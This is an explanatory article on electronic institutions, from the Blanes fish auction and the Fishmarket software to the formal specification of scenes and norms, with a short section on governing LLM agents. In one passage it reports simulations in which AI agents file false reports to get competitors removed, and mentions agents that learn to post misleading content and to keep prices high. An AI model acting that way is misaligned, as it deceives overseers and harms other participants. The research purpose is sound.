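# Electronic institutions: rule-governed environments for autonomous agents, from auction software to LLM agents

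## Why independent software agents need institutions

An electronic institution is a software environment that sets the rules for how autonomous agents interact and enforces them while the agents run. An agent is a program that acts for a person or a firm and decides for itself what to do next. It may bid in an auction, order supplies or haggle over a delivery date. The institution leaves those decisions to the agent but determines which actions each agent may take, in what order, and with what consequences. Researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona developed the idea from the 1990s onwards, beginning with the fish auction in the Catalan port of Blanes. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) applies it to governing AI language models that play competing firms.

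### Agents from different makers

A team that writes every agent in a system has little need for an institution, because it can build cooperation into the agents. Pablo Noriega, one of the Barcelona researchers, instead argues in *Fencing the Open Fields* that designers need regulating devices like those of human society once unknown agents may take part, or once the agents' autonomy may have undesirable social consequences. Such a setting is usually called an open multi-agent system. Agents from different parties may join and leave it, and its operator can neither inspect their internal workings nor rely on them.

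*Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) describes why these agents are difficult to deal with. They choose whether to follow a rule, and they may be malicious or incompetent. They act for different principals (people or firms) whose goals may conflict, and their actions carry some liability. The chapter adds that agents need an institution only if their activity recurs.

Software agents can harm other people without any malice and while doing roughly what their owners want. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) gives two examples: marketing agents that compete for attention on social media and learn to post misleading content, and pricing agents that settle on prices above the competitive level.

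### The rules of the game

Economists had already studied a similar difficulty among people. In *Institutions*, the economic historian Douglass North (1991) argued in terms of game theory that people who want to maximise their wealth will usually find it worthwhile to cooperate when they play repeatedly, know how the others have behaved in the past, and are few in number. Cooperation is hard to sustain when the game is played only once or has a known end, when players lack information about each other, and when there are many of them. An open market of software agents can easily have all three problems. A trading program may turn up once, among thousands of others, with no history that anyone can check.

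North's answer was the institution, which he defined as the "humanly devised constraints" that structure political, economic and social interaction. His later essay *Institutions and the Performance of Economies Over Time* (2005) describes institutions as the rules of the game and organisations as the players. The rules consist of formal rules, informal norms and how both are enforced. The players are groups of people with a common objective, such as firms, trade unions, political parties and universities. In football, the offside rule is part of the institution and a club is an organisation.

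The line between institutions and organisations is harder to draw when an organisation exists to guarantee a set of rules. A fish market has bidding conventions and an auction house, with staff and a bank account, that ensures buyers and sellers follow them. In *Regulating Virtual Interactions*, Noriega follows North in calling the conventions an institution, and concedes that people often "abuse language" by applying the term to the auction house too. He similarly uses "electronic institution" for both the conventions and the software that implements them. Usage has since drifted further. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) reserve "institutions" for the special agents or frameworks that monitor, enforce and maintain norms, which would be closer to organisations in North's scheme.

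North also warned that policymakers can change only the formal rules, and that a new rule will have the intended effect only if informal norms change to match it and enforcement is at least consistent with what policymakers expect. Software agents from unrelated developers may share few or no informal norms, in which case their institutions depend more on explicit rules and the means of enforcing them.

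### Roles, norms and messages that count as actions

The designer of an institution does not know which agents will join, so the rules must apply to roles, such as buyer, seller or auctioneer, rather than to named individuals. Any suitable agent may take on a role, along with its rights and duties.

A norm is an explicit rule about what an agent in a given role must, may or must not do, and when. Two examples are "a buyer who has won a box of fish must pay before taking it away" and "only the auctioneer may call a price". The condition in a norm matters as much as the duty, since the first example applies only to a buyer who has won a box.

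Software agents mostly send each other messages, and the Barcelona group made the stronger assumption that every action inside an institution is a message. Such a message is called an illocution, a term from the philosophy of language for an utterance that does something, such as an offer, a request or a promise. Noriega gives the example of a buyer at a fish auction who says "mine" while the auctioneer is calling out falling prices. The word commits the buyer to acquire the box and pay for it. It has this effect only inside the auction, because the auction house has already checked that the buyer has enough credit.

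Constitutive rules give a message its force in the world by specifying that a certain utterance, made by an agent in a certain role under certain conditions, counts as a purchase. A criminal trial, as Noriega observes, is also only an exchange of statements, but it can end in a prisoner's death because constitutive rules connect the court's sentence to what happens afterwards.

This assumption makes the institution's task much easier. If only messages affect shared affairs, software that handles every message can check everything relevant to the rules. It needs no information about what an agent believes or wants, and Noriega assumes nothing about the agents' rationality, capabilities or intentions beyond an ability to communicate. But the institution still depends on its link to the physical world, because somebody has to deliver the fish and make sure that the label on the box matches what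 is inside.

### Turnstiles and ticket inspectors

A railway can deal with fare-dodging by installing turnstiles at the entrance that open only when a passenger presents a ticket, or by leaving the platform open and sending inspectors through the trains to fine passengers who have not paid.

The turnstile is an example of regimentation, which makes a forbidden action impossible or without effect. The inspector is an example of enforcement, where the action remains possible but someone detects it and attaches a consequence. Noriega and colleagues, who call enforcement "regulation", credit the distinction in its computational form to Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot. They doubt that a regimented rule is a norm, because a constraint that nobody can break seems to them more like a physical law, such as the conservation of energy.

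Regimentation works better in software than in railway stations, where people jump barriers. If an institution blocks a bid from an agent with no credit, the bid never enters the auction, so there is no culprit to find or damage to repair. But regimentation can only prevent actions that go through the institution's own system. In an example from Noriega and colleagues, a bank can make it impossible to overdraw an account, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds.

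Regimentation also prevents justified violations. Slavkovik and colleagues imagine a driverless taxi that breaks a speed limit because its passenger is in a medical emergency. A fine can be waived afterwards, but a device that caps the car's speed will slow this journey like any other unless its designer foresaw the case, and designers can foresee every case only in small, controlled environments. They also make a point that I think matters more for designers, which is that if many agents break a rule on purpose, the rule itself may be at fault, and a system in which nobody can break it never produces that evidence. Designers are tempted to use constraints everywhere because they are so easy to impose in digital settings.

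Enforcement keeps those exceptions and that evidence, but it has drawbacks. It comes only after the harm is done, and it depends on someone noticing the breach. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in their review of the older literature, describe monitoring as a persistent technical bottleneck in systems that are only partly observable. The size of the penalty also matters, because an agent may treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule. Slavkovik and colleagues imagine another taxi that speeds along an empty road because arriving early is worth the risk of a fine.

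Agents can also turn enforcement against each other. Ye and Steinhardt ran simulations in which agents could report one another for breaking the rules, and any reported agent was immediately removed. Half of the agents were well behaved. The other half ran on models trained on bad medical advice and insecure code, unrelated to the simulations, or had prompts that pushed them to win. In a social media market and in a contest between chatbot services, agents with the bad training filed false reports against competitors, and the scheme removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In a shared fishery, the same kind of agent reported mostly real offenders, probably because overfishing by others harmed it. A sturdier design, which tracked each agent's reliability and penalised repeated false reports increasingly heavily, halved the rate at which good agents were removed while catching bad ones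 at the same rate. Because these are simulations with a language model as the judge of violations, the exact rates matter less than the weakness they expose, which is that any agent able to trigger a penalty can use it against others.

Most practical systems mix the two methods. An online market may refuse malformed bids and handle late delivery through complaints and penalties. According to Noriega and colleagues, the balance depends on practical factors such as efficiency, ease of use, accountability and risk.

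### Social laws and normative multi-agent systems

The idea of giving artificial agents a law predates electronic institutions. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, started from a plan to fill a Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. A single programmer could prevent collisions by controlling every robot, but this was unrealistic and would mean reprogramming them all whenever one arrived or left. The robots could instead resolve each conflict as it arose, through negotiation or a central controller, but this risked endless negotiation or an overloaded controller. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a middle way, in which all the robots follow laws such as keeping to the right of the path, which prevents head-on collisions without negotiation.

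They worked this out for robots on a square grid with *n* rows and *n* columns. A very strict law requires all the robots to follow one another along a fixed winding route through every square. This prevents collisions, but a robot may need on the order of *n*² steps to reach a square next door. A more permissive law lets each robot plan its own route. It lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the first, with priority rules at the junctions, and assumes that robots can see their immediate neighbours. If the robots are few relative to the size of the grid, a trip that would take a lone robot *t* units of time takes at most about *t* + 2*n*. For a trip of length *n*, that is at most about three times as long as on an empty grid.

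The general version treats a social law as a set of constraints, each of which forbids an action under a given condition. Shoham and Tennenholtz use the term "focal" states for the situations that agents may need to start from or reach. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent has a lawful plan that will take it from one to the other whatever the other agents lawfully do. A stricter law makes the other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer moves of its own. Finding a useful law is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly, though the problem becomes tractable under some restrictions. A designer does this work once, before the agents start, so a slow computation may be acceptable.

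All of this depends on agents obeying the laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledged this, and ended by asking how vulnerable such a society would be to "rogue agents". Tennenholtz (1998) returned to the problem, noting that when each agent has a different designer, it may be irrational for some of them to follow a given law. Keeping to the right is in every agent's interest once the others do it, but paying for a box of fish is not in the buyer's interest once the box is in the van.

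The field of normative multi-agent systems grew up around this problem. These systems represent norms explicitly, so that agents can follow or break them and the system can monitor or change them. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre (2009) write in *Ruling the Blocks World* that the designer must also organise the system so that the norms do not remain a "dead letter". Part of the field studies how norms emerge as agents interact and learn. Electronic institutions belong to the other part, in which a designer sets the rules and builds the mechanisms that uphold them.

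### Environment, agent runtime and governance layer

It helps to separate three parts of that machinery. The environment holds the shared state and computes how actions change it. In a market, it records who owns what and transfers the goods and money when a sale goes through. (Older papers often use "environment" to mean the institution itself.) The agent runtime is the software that runs one agent, and it normally belongs to that agent's owner. The governance layer sits outside the agents, holds the rules, checks actions against them and applies consequences.

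When a buyer agent makes a bid, its runtime decides on an amount and sends a message. The governance layer checks whether the agent has the role of buyer, whether bidding is open and whether the agent has enough credit. If the bid is valid and wins, the environment transfers the goods and the money, and the runtime receives the result and plans its next move. A small program might handle all of this in one file, but what the agent wants, what the rules allow and what happens as a result are still separate questions. Separating them in the software also helps research. Ye and Steinhardt could compare five enforcement mechanisms across the same three simulated environments because the mechanism was a replaceable part.

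In older work, the runtime usually held a program with explicit rules and goals. In recent work, it often holds an LLM agent, which *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes as a large language model equipped with a role description, memory, a means of planning, and tools such as web search or code execution. The agent's behaviour comes from patterns learned in training and from the text it is given, and is hard to predict by inspecting its internals.

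The effect of a rule written into an LLM agent's prompt, the text that instructs the model, depends on whether the model follows it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that such instructions do not bind as institutions do, and they place their rules and sanctions in an external layer. Where the rules are placed matters even more for control-oriented oversight, meaning safeguards designed to hold even if an AI system deliberately tries to defeat them.

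## The fish auction at Blanes and its software counterpart

Blanes is a small port on the Costa Brava that had a fleet of about 70 boats in the 1990s. The Barcelona researchers knew its fish auction well because their institute used to be in the town. Noriega (1999) described the auction in *Agent Mediated Auctions*, the printed version of his 1997 doctoral thesis. The auction house had no written rules, so he had to rely on a series of visits and on what the staff and buyers told him.

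### The auction hall

The fishermen's guild ran the hall, or *llotja*, under a lease from the government and held a sale there twice a day. Each boat counted as one seller. The crew sorted the catch into boxes of a single species and quality and carried them into the hall, where an employee called the admitter graded, weighed and tagged them. Boats sold in the order they entered the port. The starting price was usually 20% above the last price for the same kind of fish on an earlier market day, and sellers could not set a minimum.

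The buyers were wholesalers, fishmongers and restaurant owners, and each needed a credit line with the auction house. In the electronic sales, each buyer carried an infrared device with one button. The auctioneer started a clock on two large display boards, and the price fell every second until a buyer pressed the button, which meant "mine". The winner took as many boxes of the lot as she wanted, and the auctioneer offered the rest again at 1.2 times the price she had paid. Buyers could see the boards from the bar upstairs, so they could bid from there without being seen by their rivals.

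The house charged each purchase to the buyer's account immediately, and most buyers settled their accounts once a week. Buyers took the boxes away themselves. The boats were paid every two weeks. The house charged the seller a commission of 2% and the buyer 2.5%.

In return, the house guaranteed sellers payment for every box sold, so it carried the risk that a buyer would default. Buyers got fish that a third party had weighed and graded, and a refund if the auctioneer agreed that a box was worse than its label. The house also kept each buyer's credit balance secret from other buyers and announced a bidder's name only when the bid won.

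The auction system applied some of the house's rules automatically. If two buyers pressed their buttons at the same moment, the system detected the tie and restarted the lot at a price 20% higher, and nobody could override it. Noriega calls such rules structural, and they are examples of regimentation. Other rules left room for judgement. When a buyer ran out of credit, her button stopped working, but she could ask the auctioneer for more credit on the spot. If the staff approved, the auctioneer sold the lot again by voice. Refusing would protect the house against a bad debt but might exclude the person willing to pay the most.

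Some rules were harder to uphold. Sellers had a reason to hide poor fish in a good lot. The house guarded against this with the admitter's grading, the auctioneer's power to split a lot, and the refund, but a seller could still get past all three. Sellers could also avoid tax and commission by selling outside the hall. The house had no mechanism of its own to prevent this and relied on the tax authorities.

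Noriega thought that electronic bidding had probably made the auction fairer and more reliable but somewhat less flexible, and he did not conclude that the house should automate everything it could. A program could easily have set the pause between lots, for example, but a good auctioneer adjusted it to the mood of the buyers, and this put nobody at a disadvantage.

### From conventions to dialogues

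Noriega designed an auction house for the internet by treating the whole process as a set of conversations. Pressing the button, calling a price, registering a box and asking for payment all became messages. For each message, he specified who could send it, when, and what it changed.

Noriega called the idealised version Fishmarket. In it, buyers and sellers never speak to each other, only to the staff, and software agents can fill the staff roles. A seller admitter registers the goods and a seller manager pays for them. A buyer admitter lets buyers in and a buyer manager keeps their credit accounts. The auctioneer runs the sale, and a market boss opens and closes the market. At Blanes the boss could also overrule the admitter and the auctioneer, but Noriega replaced most such staff discretion with fixed rules.

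He drew each recurring conversation, which he called a scene, as a diagram of states joined by the messages that lead from one to the next. In the credit check, the auctioneer asks the buyer manager whether a bidder can afford the current price. The buyer manager answers that the bid is valid, that the bidder must pay a fine, or that the bidder must leave the market. The answer determines what the auctioneer does next. A message that does not fit the current state has no effect.

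Some conventions had to change. A program cannot inspect a box of squid over the internet, so Noriega suggested trading goods that a standard description can identify, such as books or airline tickets. He let sellers set a reserve price, below which the goods would not be sold, and dropped the buyer's option of taking only part of a lot. Buyers could also no longer enter or leave during the bidding. At Blanes everyone in the hall saw the same clock, but on a network the auctioneer must ensure that each buyer receives the same offer and has the same time to answer, which is easier if the group of buyers stays fixed until the round ends.

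The Java program FM96.5 implemented this design. Its programmers wrote the staff's rules directly into the code, which, according to Noriega, made the staff agents efficient but inflexible.

### How a round works

Rodríguez-Aguilar, Martín and colleagues set out the downward bidding protocol as an algorithm in *Competitive Scenarios for Heterogeneous Trading Agents*. The auctioneer takes the next item, calls its starting price and waits for a fixed time. The next step depends on the number of bids.

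If no one bids, the auctioneer lowers the price by a fixed step and calls again, or withdraws the item if the price has already reached the reserve.

If there is one bid, the buyer manager checks the bidder's credit. A bidder who can pay gets the item; otherwise, the bidder is fined a set fraction of the price, and the auctioneer restarts the auction of that item at a higher price. If the bidder cannot afford even the fine, the house expels it and, under Noriega's rules, keeps its remaining credit.

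If there are two or more bids, nobody gets the item and the auctioneer restarts the bidding at a higher price. After a set number of ties in a row, the auctioneer picks one of the tied bidders at random and checks its credit as usual.

Here is one round with invented names and numbers. The starting price is 80, the reserve is 40 and the price falls by 10 at each call. The fine is 25% of the price, and a restart raises the price by 25%. Ada has 200 in credit, Bel has 150 and Carla has 40.

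| Price called | Bids | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Carla | Carla cannot pay 80 but can pay the fine of 20. Her credit falls to 20 and the item restarts at 100. |
| 100, 90, 80, 70 | None | The price falls by 10 after each call. |
| 60 | Ada and Bel | They tie, and the item restarts at 75. |
| 75 | None | The price falls to 65. |
| 65 | Ada | Ada can pay. She gets the item and has 135 left. |

Ada pays 5 more than the price at which she tied with Bel, because if she had waited for the next call, at 55, she might have tied again or lost the item. If Carla had started with only 10, she could not have paid the fine and would have been expelled.

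The fine is a departure from Blanes, where the button of a buyer without credit did not work, so the bid never happened. In FM96.5 the bid reaches the auctioneer, who declares it invalid and punishes the bidder. Even an invalid bid stops the sale and pushes up the price for everyone else. Without a fine, a buyer with no money could do this forever. Noriega observes that if each false bid is fined and buyers have limited funds, the interruptions must eventually stop.

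The limit on ties was also new, and was added because the bidders might be programs. Two people rarely press a button at the same instant many times in a row, but two programs with the same strategy might tie at every restart and drive the price up without end. The published algorithm does not prevent every endless series of ties, because it resets the count of ties whenever a call draws no bids. Suppose two agents both bid as soon as the price is 60 or less. They tie, stay silent after the restart until the price comes down again, and then tie once more with the count back at zero. As written, the algorithm would let them continue indefinitely.

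### Connecting agents that nobody had checked

Outside traders, whether people or programs, could reach the market only through software that belonged to the institution. Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues call this software a remote control, after the device used at Blanes. It gave each trader a permanent identity and passed on only the messages that the protocol allowed at that moment.

In the downward auction, a buyer agent could send three kinds of message: a request for admission with a name and password, a bid, and a request to leave. A bid contained no price, because it accepted the price the auctioneer had just called. The agent could receive sixteen kinds of message, about such things as offers, sales, ties and fines. The buyer manager kept the credit accounts, so an agent could not lie about its funds.

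*Trading Agents in Auction-based Tournaments* (Cortés and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2000) describes a later version of the same device, called an "interagent". The institution owned it, but the trader's agent started it as a separate process on the same computer. The agent exchanged plain text with the interagent, which held the network connection to the market, so programmers could write their agents in almost any language.

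This was convenient, but it meant that part of the institution's software could run on a machine the trader controlled. In a market with real money, a trader might try to modify that software. The credit check would still hold, because it happened inside the auction house, but rules that only the interagent enforced would be less secure.

The arrangement also could not control what traders did elsewhere. Noriega deliberately left agreements between buyers out of the protocol because he regarded them as happening outside the market. Two agents that agreed in advance not to bid against each other would break no Fishmarket rule.

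### The tournaments

Since the auction house did not rely on assumptions about its bidders, it could also be used to compare them. Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues extended FM96.5 into a test bed, FM97.6. An experimenter could choose the goods, the buyers' credit, the timing and the scoring method, then repeat the same auction as often as necessary. The software recorded every message, so the experimenter could replay an auction step by step.

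The first tournament took place at the Technical University of Catalonia, with eleven buyer agents written by final-year students. It consisted of 21 auctions of cod, tuna, prawns, halibut and haddock, with 1 to 15 boxes of each. Every buyer began each auction with 50,000 pesetas. Each box had a resale price, and a buyer profited by paying less than that. The auctioneer called a new price every second, in steps of 10 pesetas. The students knew how the software generated the starting and resale prices, but not the reserve prices.

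Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues report that the conditions favoured agents that bought as much as possible as early as possible, and that the short delays disadvantaged agents that deliberated before bidding. They do not name a winner.

The first observation follows almost directly from the set-up. The starting prices of the 40 or so boxes in an average auction added up to around 90,000 pesetas, while the eleven buyers had 550,000 pesetas between them. The average resale price of each kind of fish was also higher than its average starting price. An agent that bid at the first call would therefore usually make a profit, and one that waited for a lower price would usually lose the box to another buyer. So the result reflects the market more than the merits of greedy agents in general. In a 1997 master's thesis, María del Carmen de Toro varied the conditions and found that deliberative agents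 did better, relative to simple reactive ones, when resources were scarcer and the agents had more experience, as long as the delays were long enough.

Money was scarcer in the third tournament, held at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne. Each buyer had 10,000 pesetas, so some auctions had plenty of fish for the money available and others had very few fish. The scoring also rewarded improvement by multiplying the profit from auction number *i* by the natural logarithm of *i* + 1, so a peseta earned in the twentieth auction counted more than four times as much as one earned in the first.

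This time no single approach suited every auction. Cortés and Rodríguez-Aguilar report that a cautious agent, called did, scored very well when there was a lot of fish, and a more aggressive one, called Bond, did so when there was little. The winner, aai4, used rules that took account of the type of goods, its own opportunities and those of its rivals as a group. Its programmers had tuned it through training before the tournament.

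More sophisticated agents did not always do better, however. An agent called yves looked for past rounds similar to the current one and adjusted its bid according to the winners' profits in those rounds. It was the least successful of the agents that Cortés and Rodríguez-Aguilar discuss, partly because a tournament of at most twenty auctions gave it too few similar rounds to learn from. They publish no scores, and the agents were student projects, so the tournament is weak evidence about which strategy is best.

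It is better evidence about the auction house. The agents that competed in Lausanne had little in common internally. One followed trained rules, one searched its memory of earlier rounds, and others worked from expected profits. The auctioneer needed only each bidder's identity, price and credit, which the institution already held. Noriega later recalled that the move to software required some changes to the auction, such as a clock suited to fast bidders and a way to break ties. These were changes to the rules, which the house could state and enforce without information about how buyers made their decisions. The same approach later supported MASFIT, a system for remote bidding at real fish auctions.

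## How an institution is specified

The rules of the fish auction were part of FM96.5's code, so a different market would have needed a different program. The Barcelona group later separated the rules from the program. A designer describes the institution in a standard format, and general-purpose software reads the description and runs it. *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2004) requires the description to contain a common language for the agents, the conversations they may hold, the routes between those conversations, and the obligations that arise from what they have said.

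An imaginary auction house sells antique clocks in English auctions, in which buyers outbid each other until nobody will go higher, and the last bidder wins. Two of its buyers are software agents called Ada and Bel.

### What the model assumes

Arcos and colleagues restrict themselves to open systems whose agents are independent and willing to follow a common, explicit set of conventions. This excludes a dealer who insists on buying clocks privately and an intruder who attacks the auction house's computers instead of bidding.

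Yet they also warn that nobody can expect self-interested agents to follow the institution's rules, so their software checks each message at run time. The two statements are compatible only if "willing to conform" means no more than accepting that an agent's messages pass through the institution and have no effect unless the rules allow them. The agent may still attempt an improper bid or plan not to pay. *Communicating Open Systems* (2012), by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, gives a fuller formal account of the model and similarly excludes systems whose members are unable or unwilling to comply with any governance.

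The participants are assumed to be agents, human or software, that persist, have an identity, can communicate and can take on commitments. An anonymous bidder that vanishes after each sale does not qualify, because it could not be held to a promise.

Interactions are also repetitive, so a designer can write each procedure once. A negotiation that will happen only once falls outside the model.

As in Fishmarket, every interaction is a message or has one attached. A glance between two dealers therefore does not count, and the theft of a clock counts only once somebody reports it.

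Finally, only messages from participating agents change the shared state. If a court rules that a clock is stolen, the ruling has no effect inside the auction until an agent with the authority to withdraw the clock does so. The model does not strictly follow this assumption, because a conversation can also move on when a set time passes without a message.

Arcos and colleagues call these assumptions "rather innocent". That is reasonable for an auction, where almost everything important is already an announcement, a bid or a payment order, but less so where agents act on the world directly. For example, a warehouse robot that drives into a shelf damages it whether or not the robot sends a message.

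### The dialogical framework

A message in the model has the form ι(speaker, hearer, φ, *t*), where ι is the kind of act (such as a declaration, request or promise), φ is the content, and *t* is the time. When Ada bids 120 euros for a clock, her message might be commit(Ada, auctioneer, bid(clock7, 120), 10:02).

The dialogical framework defines everything that such messages may contain and who may send them. Formally, it is a list of six parts:

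```
DF = ⟨O, L, I, R_I, R_E, R_S⟩
```

The ontology, O, is the institution's vocabulary, with terms such as lot, price, bid and payment. It must cover everything a valid message or a rule can refer to. If the designer leaves out a term for damage, no buyer can complain inside the institution that a clock arrived broken. L is the language that combines these terms into statements, and I is the set of acts, which in the auction house are declare, commit and request.

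The other three parts concern roles. The internal roles, R_I, belong to the house's staff: the auctioneer, the cashier and the clerk who admits buyers. The external roles, R_E, are buyer and seller. An outside agent cannot take an internal role, so Ada cannot become the auctioneer. R_S contains the relationships between roles. For example, the house might forbid an agent to be an auctioneer and a buyer at the same time, or give one role authority over another. One role can also include others. *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions*, by Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, describes a commodity market in which any agent authorised as a trader may also act as a buyer or a seller.

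All agents in the same role should have the same rights, duties and opportunities. If the auction house wants to give favoured customers more time to bid, it has to create a separate role for them, which makes the privilege visible in the specification.

The framework defines which messages can be valid, but not when they are valid. For example, it allows an auctioneer to send "Sold", but does not specify that someone must have made a bid first.

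### The bidding scene

The scene, which Noriega had drawn as a diagram of states, supplies the missing order. The house repeats the bidding scene for each clock. The formal definition of a scene has eleven parts:

```
s = ⟨R, DF_S, W, w_0, W_f, (WA_r), (WE_r), Θ, λ, min, Max⟩
```

| Part | What it specifies | In the bidding scene |
|---|---|---|
| R | The roles that take part | Auctioneer and buyer |
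| DF_S | The portion of the dialogical framework in use | Offers, bids and sales, but no payments |
| W, w_0, W_f | The states of the conversation, including the initial state and the final ones | Ready, opened, contested, closing and finished |
| WA_r | The states at which agents in role *r* may enter | Ready, for both roles |
| WE_r | The states at which agents in role *r* may leave | Finished, for both roles |
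| Θ | The arcs that lead from one state to another | Six arcs |
| λ | The label on each arc, which is either a message pattern with any constraints, or a time limit | The labels in the next table |
| min, Max | The smallest and largest number of agents in each role | One auctioneer, and from 2 to 100 buyers |

The choice of exit states affects the auction. Buyers may leave only when the scene has finished, so the leading bidder cannot withdraw just before the sale.

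The arcs of the bidding scene are as follows.

| From | To | What moves the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | Opened | The auctioneer offers a clock to all buyers at a starting price. |
| Opened | Contested | A buyer bids at least the starting price. |
| Opened | Finished | Sixty seconds pass without a valid bid. |
| Contested | Contested | A buyer bids more than the last bid. |
| Contested | Closing | Thirty seconds pass without a valid bid. |
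| Closing | Finished | The auctioneer declares the clock sold to the last bidder at the last bid. |

The labels are patterns with blanks, because the designer cannot know who will bid or when. When an agent sends a message that fits a pattern, its details fill the blanks, and the scene records them so that later constraints can refer to them. D'Inverno and colleagues mark a value in the new message with a question mark and a remembered value with an exclamation mark. They write the rule that each bid must beat the highest one by at least five euros as ?bid ≥ !highestbid + 5EUR. Without such a constraint, the designer would need a separate state for every possible price.

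Suppose the auctioneer has offered a clock at 100 euros, and the conversation is in the opened state.

Ada bids 120. She is a buyer, she has addressed the auctioneer, and 120 is above the starting price. The conversation moves to the contested state, and the record shows Ada as the last bidder, at 120.

Bel bids 115. Her message has the right form, and buyers may bid in this state, but 115 does not exceed 120. The bid is inadmissible, so the state and the record do not change and Ada still leads. In their 2012 account, d'Inverno and colleagues measure silence from the last successful message, so Bel could not keep the auction open by repeatedly sending inadmissible bids.

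Bel then bids 130. The conversation follows the arc from the contested state back to itself, and the bid to beat becomes 130. When nobody answers for thirty seconds, the conversation moves to the closing state, and the auctioneer declares the clock sold to Bel for 130 euros.

### The performative structure

Bel still has to pay, and she had to gain admission before she could bid. These are separate conversations with different staff. The performative structure connects them:

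```
PS = ⟨S, T, s_0, s_Ω, E, f_L, f_T, f_E^O, C, ML, μ⟩
```

S is the set of scenes, which in the auction house are entry, admission, bidding, settlement and exit. The entry scene is s_0 and the exit scene is s_Ω. Agents move between scenes through junctions called transitions, which make up the set T. Each arc in E runs from a scene to a transition or from a transition to a scene.

The remaining parts control how agents move between scenes. The function f_L labels every arc with the agents and roles that may use it. C attaches further conditions, written in a language called ML. The function f_T gives each transition its type. At an "or" transition, agents choose where to go next. At an "and" transition, they wait for each other before they continue, possibly into several scenes at once. The function f_E^O specifies whether agents who leave a transition join one running copy of the next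 scene, some of the copies, all of them, or a new one. μ marks the scenes that may have several copies running at once, so the house could sell clocks in two rooms simultaneously.

D'Inverno and colleagues give two examples from a fish market that would also suit the clock auction. A buyer who leaves the auction reaches an "or" transition, with one arc to the settlement scene and another to the exit. Buyers can take the exit arc only if they have made no purchases, so Ada, who bought nothing, may go home, but Bel, who bought something, can go only to settlement. At closing time, an "and" transition holds the auctioneer, the accountant and the two administrators until all four have arrived, then lets them out together.

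Arcos and colleagues define transitions as a special type of scene because their model treats everything as dialogue. They admit that this makes transitions somewhat artificial, since agents do not converse in them.

### A rule that the winner must pay

The arcs leave Bel only one way forward, but she may simply stay where she is. To express her duty to pay, Arcos and colleagues add normative rules, which link messages in one scene to messages that an agent must send later, often in another scene. A rule has this form:

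```
( uttered(s_1, w_1, i_1) ∧ … ∧ e_1 ∧ … )
    →  ( uttered(s'_1, w'_1, i'_1) ∧ … ∧ e'_1 ∧ … )
```

The expression uttered(*s*, *w*, *i*) means that an agent has sent a message matching the pattern *i* while scene *s* was in state *w*. The designer may leave out the state if it does not matter. Each *e* is a condition on the details of the messages, such as an amount or a time. If agents have sent the messages on the left and the conditions there hold, agents must send the messages on the right.

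For the auction house, the rule that the winner must pay could be:

```
uttered(bidding, closing, declare(a, all, sold(lot, b, p), t))
    →  uttered(settlement, due, request(b, c, charge(lot, q), t'))
       ∧ q = p  ∧ t' ≤ t + 7 days
```

In words, if auctioneer *a* declares a lot sold to buyer *b* at price *p*, then *b* must ask cashier *c* within seven days to charge *p* to her account. Without the deadline, a buyer who had not paid could always claim that she was about to.

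When the auctioneer declares the clock sold to Bel, the left side of the rule becomes true and she acquires an obligation to pay 130 euros. The right side describes the message that would fulfil this obligation, but the rule does not send it. Bel's program may contain a bug, her owner may have no money, or her programmer may have told her to abandon any purchase she regrets. The house cannot send the message for her, because the rule requires it to come from the buyer. After seven days, the records contain a sale and no payment, which is enough to establish that Bel broke the rule. A fine or a ban would need further provisions.

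The arrow can mislead, because Arcos and colleagues read its right side as a list of obligations. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is false when A is true and B is not, so Bel's failure to pay would make the rule false. *Model Checking Electronic Institutions* (Huget, Esteva and colleagues, 2002) gives an earlier textual format in which the obligations are easier to see. Each norm ends in a list of obligations, and each entry names the agent, the message it must send and the scene in which it must send it.

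Prohibitions fit the format less well. Arcos and colleagues mention them as one purpose of normative rules, but the published form has no symbol for "not". Designers usually forbid a message by giving it no arc in the scene.

### Payment as an effect of the sale

In the 2012 account, d'Inverno and colleagues handle payment differently, by attaching updates to the arcs. An update changes recorded facts once a message has passed the checks. In their fish market, the auctioneer's announcement of a sale deducts the price from the winner's credit and adds the fee to the house's earnings. If the clock auction used this design, Bel would pay automatically at the moment of sale.

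This is more dependable than an obligation, but it works only if the house already controls the buyer's money or has granted her credit, as the fish auction at Blanes had. It also works only for duties that a change in the records can fulfil, such as moving 130 euros from one account to another. A seller who has promised to pack and deliver a clock still has an obligation that she may neglect.

In the earlier definition of a scene, arcs specified which messages were valid but did not formally define what those messages changed. Updates add that definition. D'Inverno and colleagues use four languages: a domain language for the things agents talk about, an attribute language for recorded facts such as a buyer's credit, a constraint language for the conditions on a message, and an update language for its effects. Whoever builds the system chooses the exact grammar of each language.

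An agent can be in several scenes at once. If Bel bids in two rooms at the same time, the model represents her as two processes, each with one role in one scene. She may leave the institution only from the exit scene, and only if none of her processes is still active elsewhere.

The full account is 47 linked definitions in Z, a software specification notation based on set theory and logic. Existing tools can check Z definitions for syntax and type errors. However, the model no longer has a separate component for normative rules. D'Inverno and colleagues regard permissions and obligations as implicit in the arcs, constraints and updates, but accept that explicit norms would help agents and designers reason about the rules. Adding them would require new operations to create and remove obligations. So the later model specifies the effects of a message more precisely than the earlier one, but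 is less able to express a duty that an agent might fail to perform.

### What ISLANDER can check

The Barcelona group built an editor called ISLANDER for writing these specifications. The designer draws the roles, scenes and performative structure as graphs and enters the remaining details in forms. ISLANDER can check the specification before any agent joins, a step its developers call static verification.

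One of its simple checks is that every element mentioned is also defined, so a rule about the settlement scene produces an error if the designer has forgotten to create that scene.

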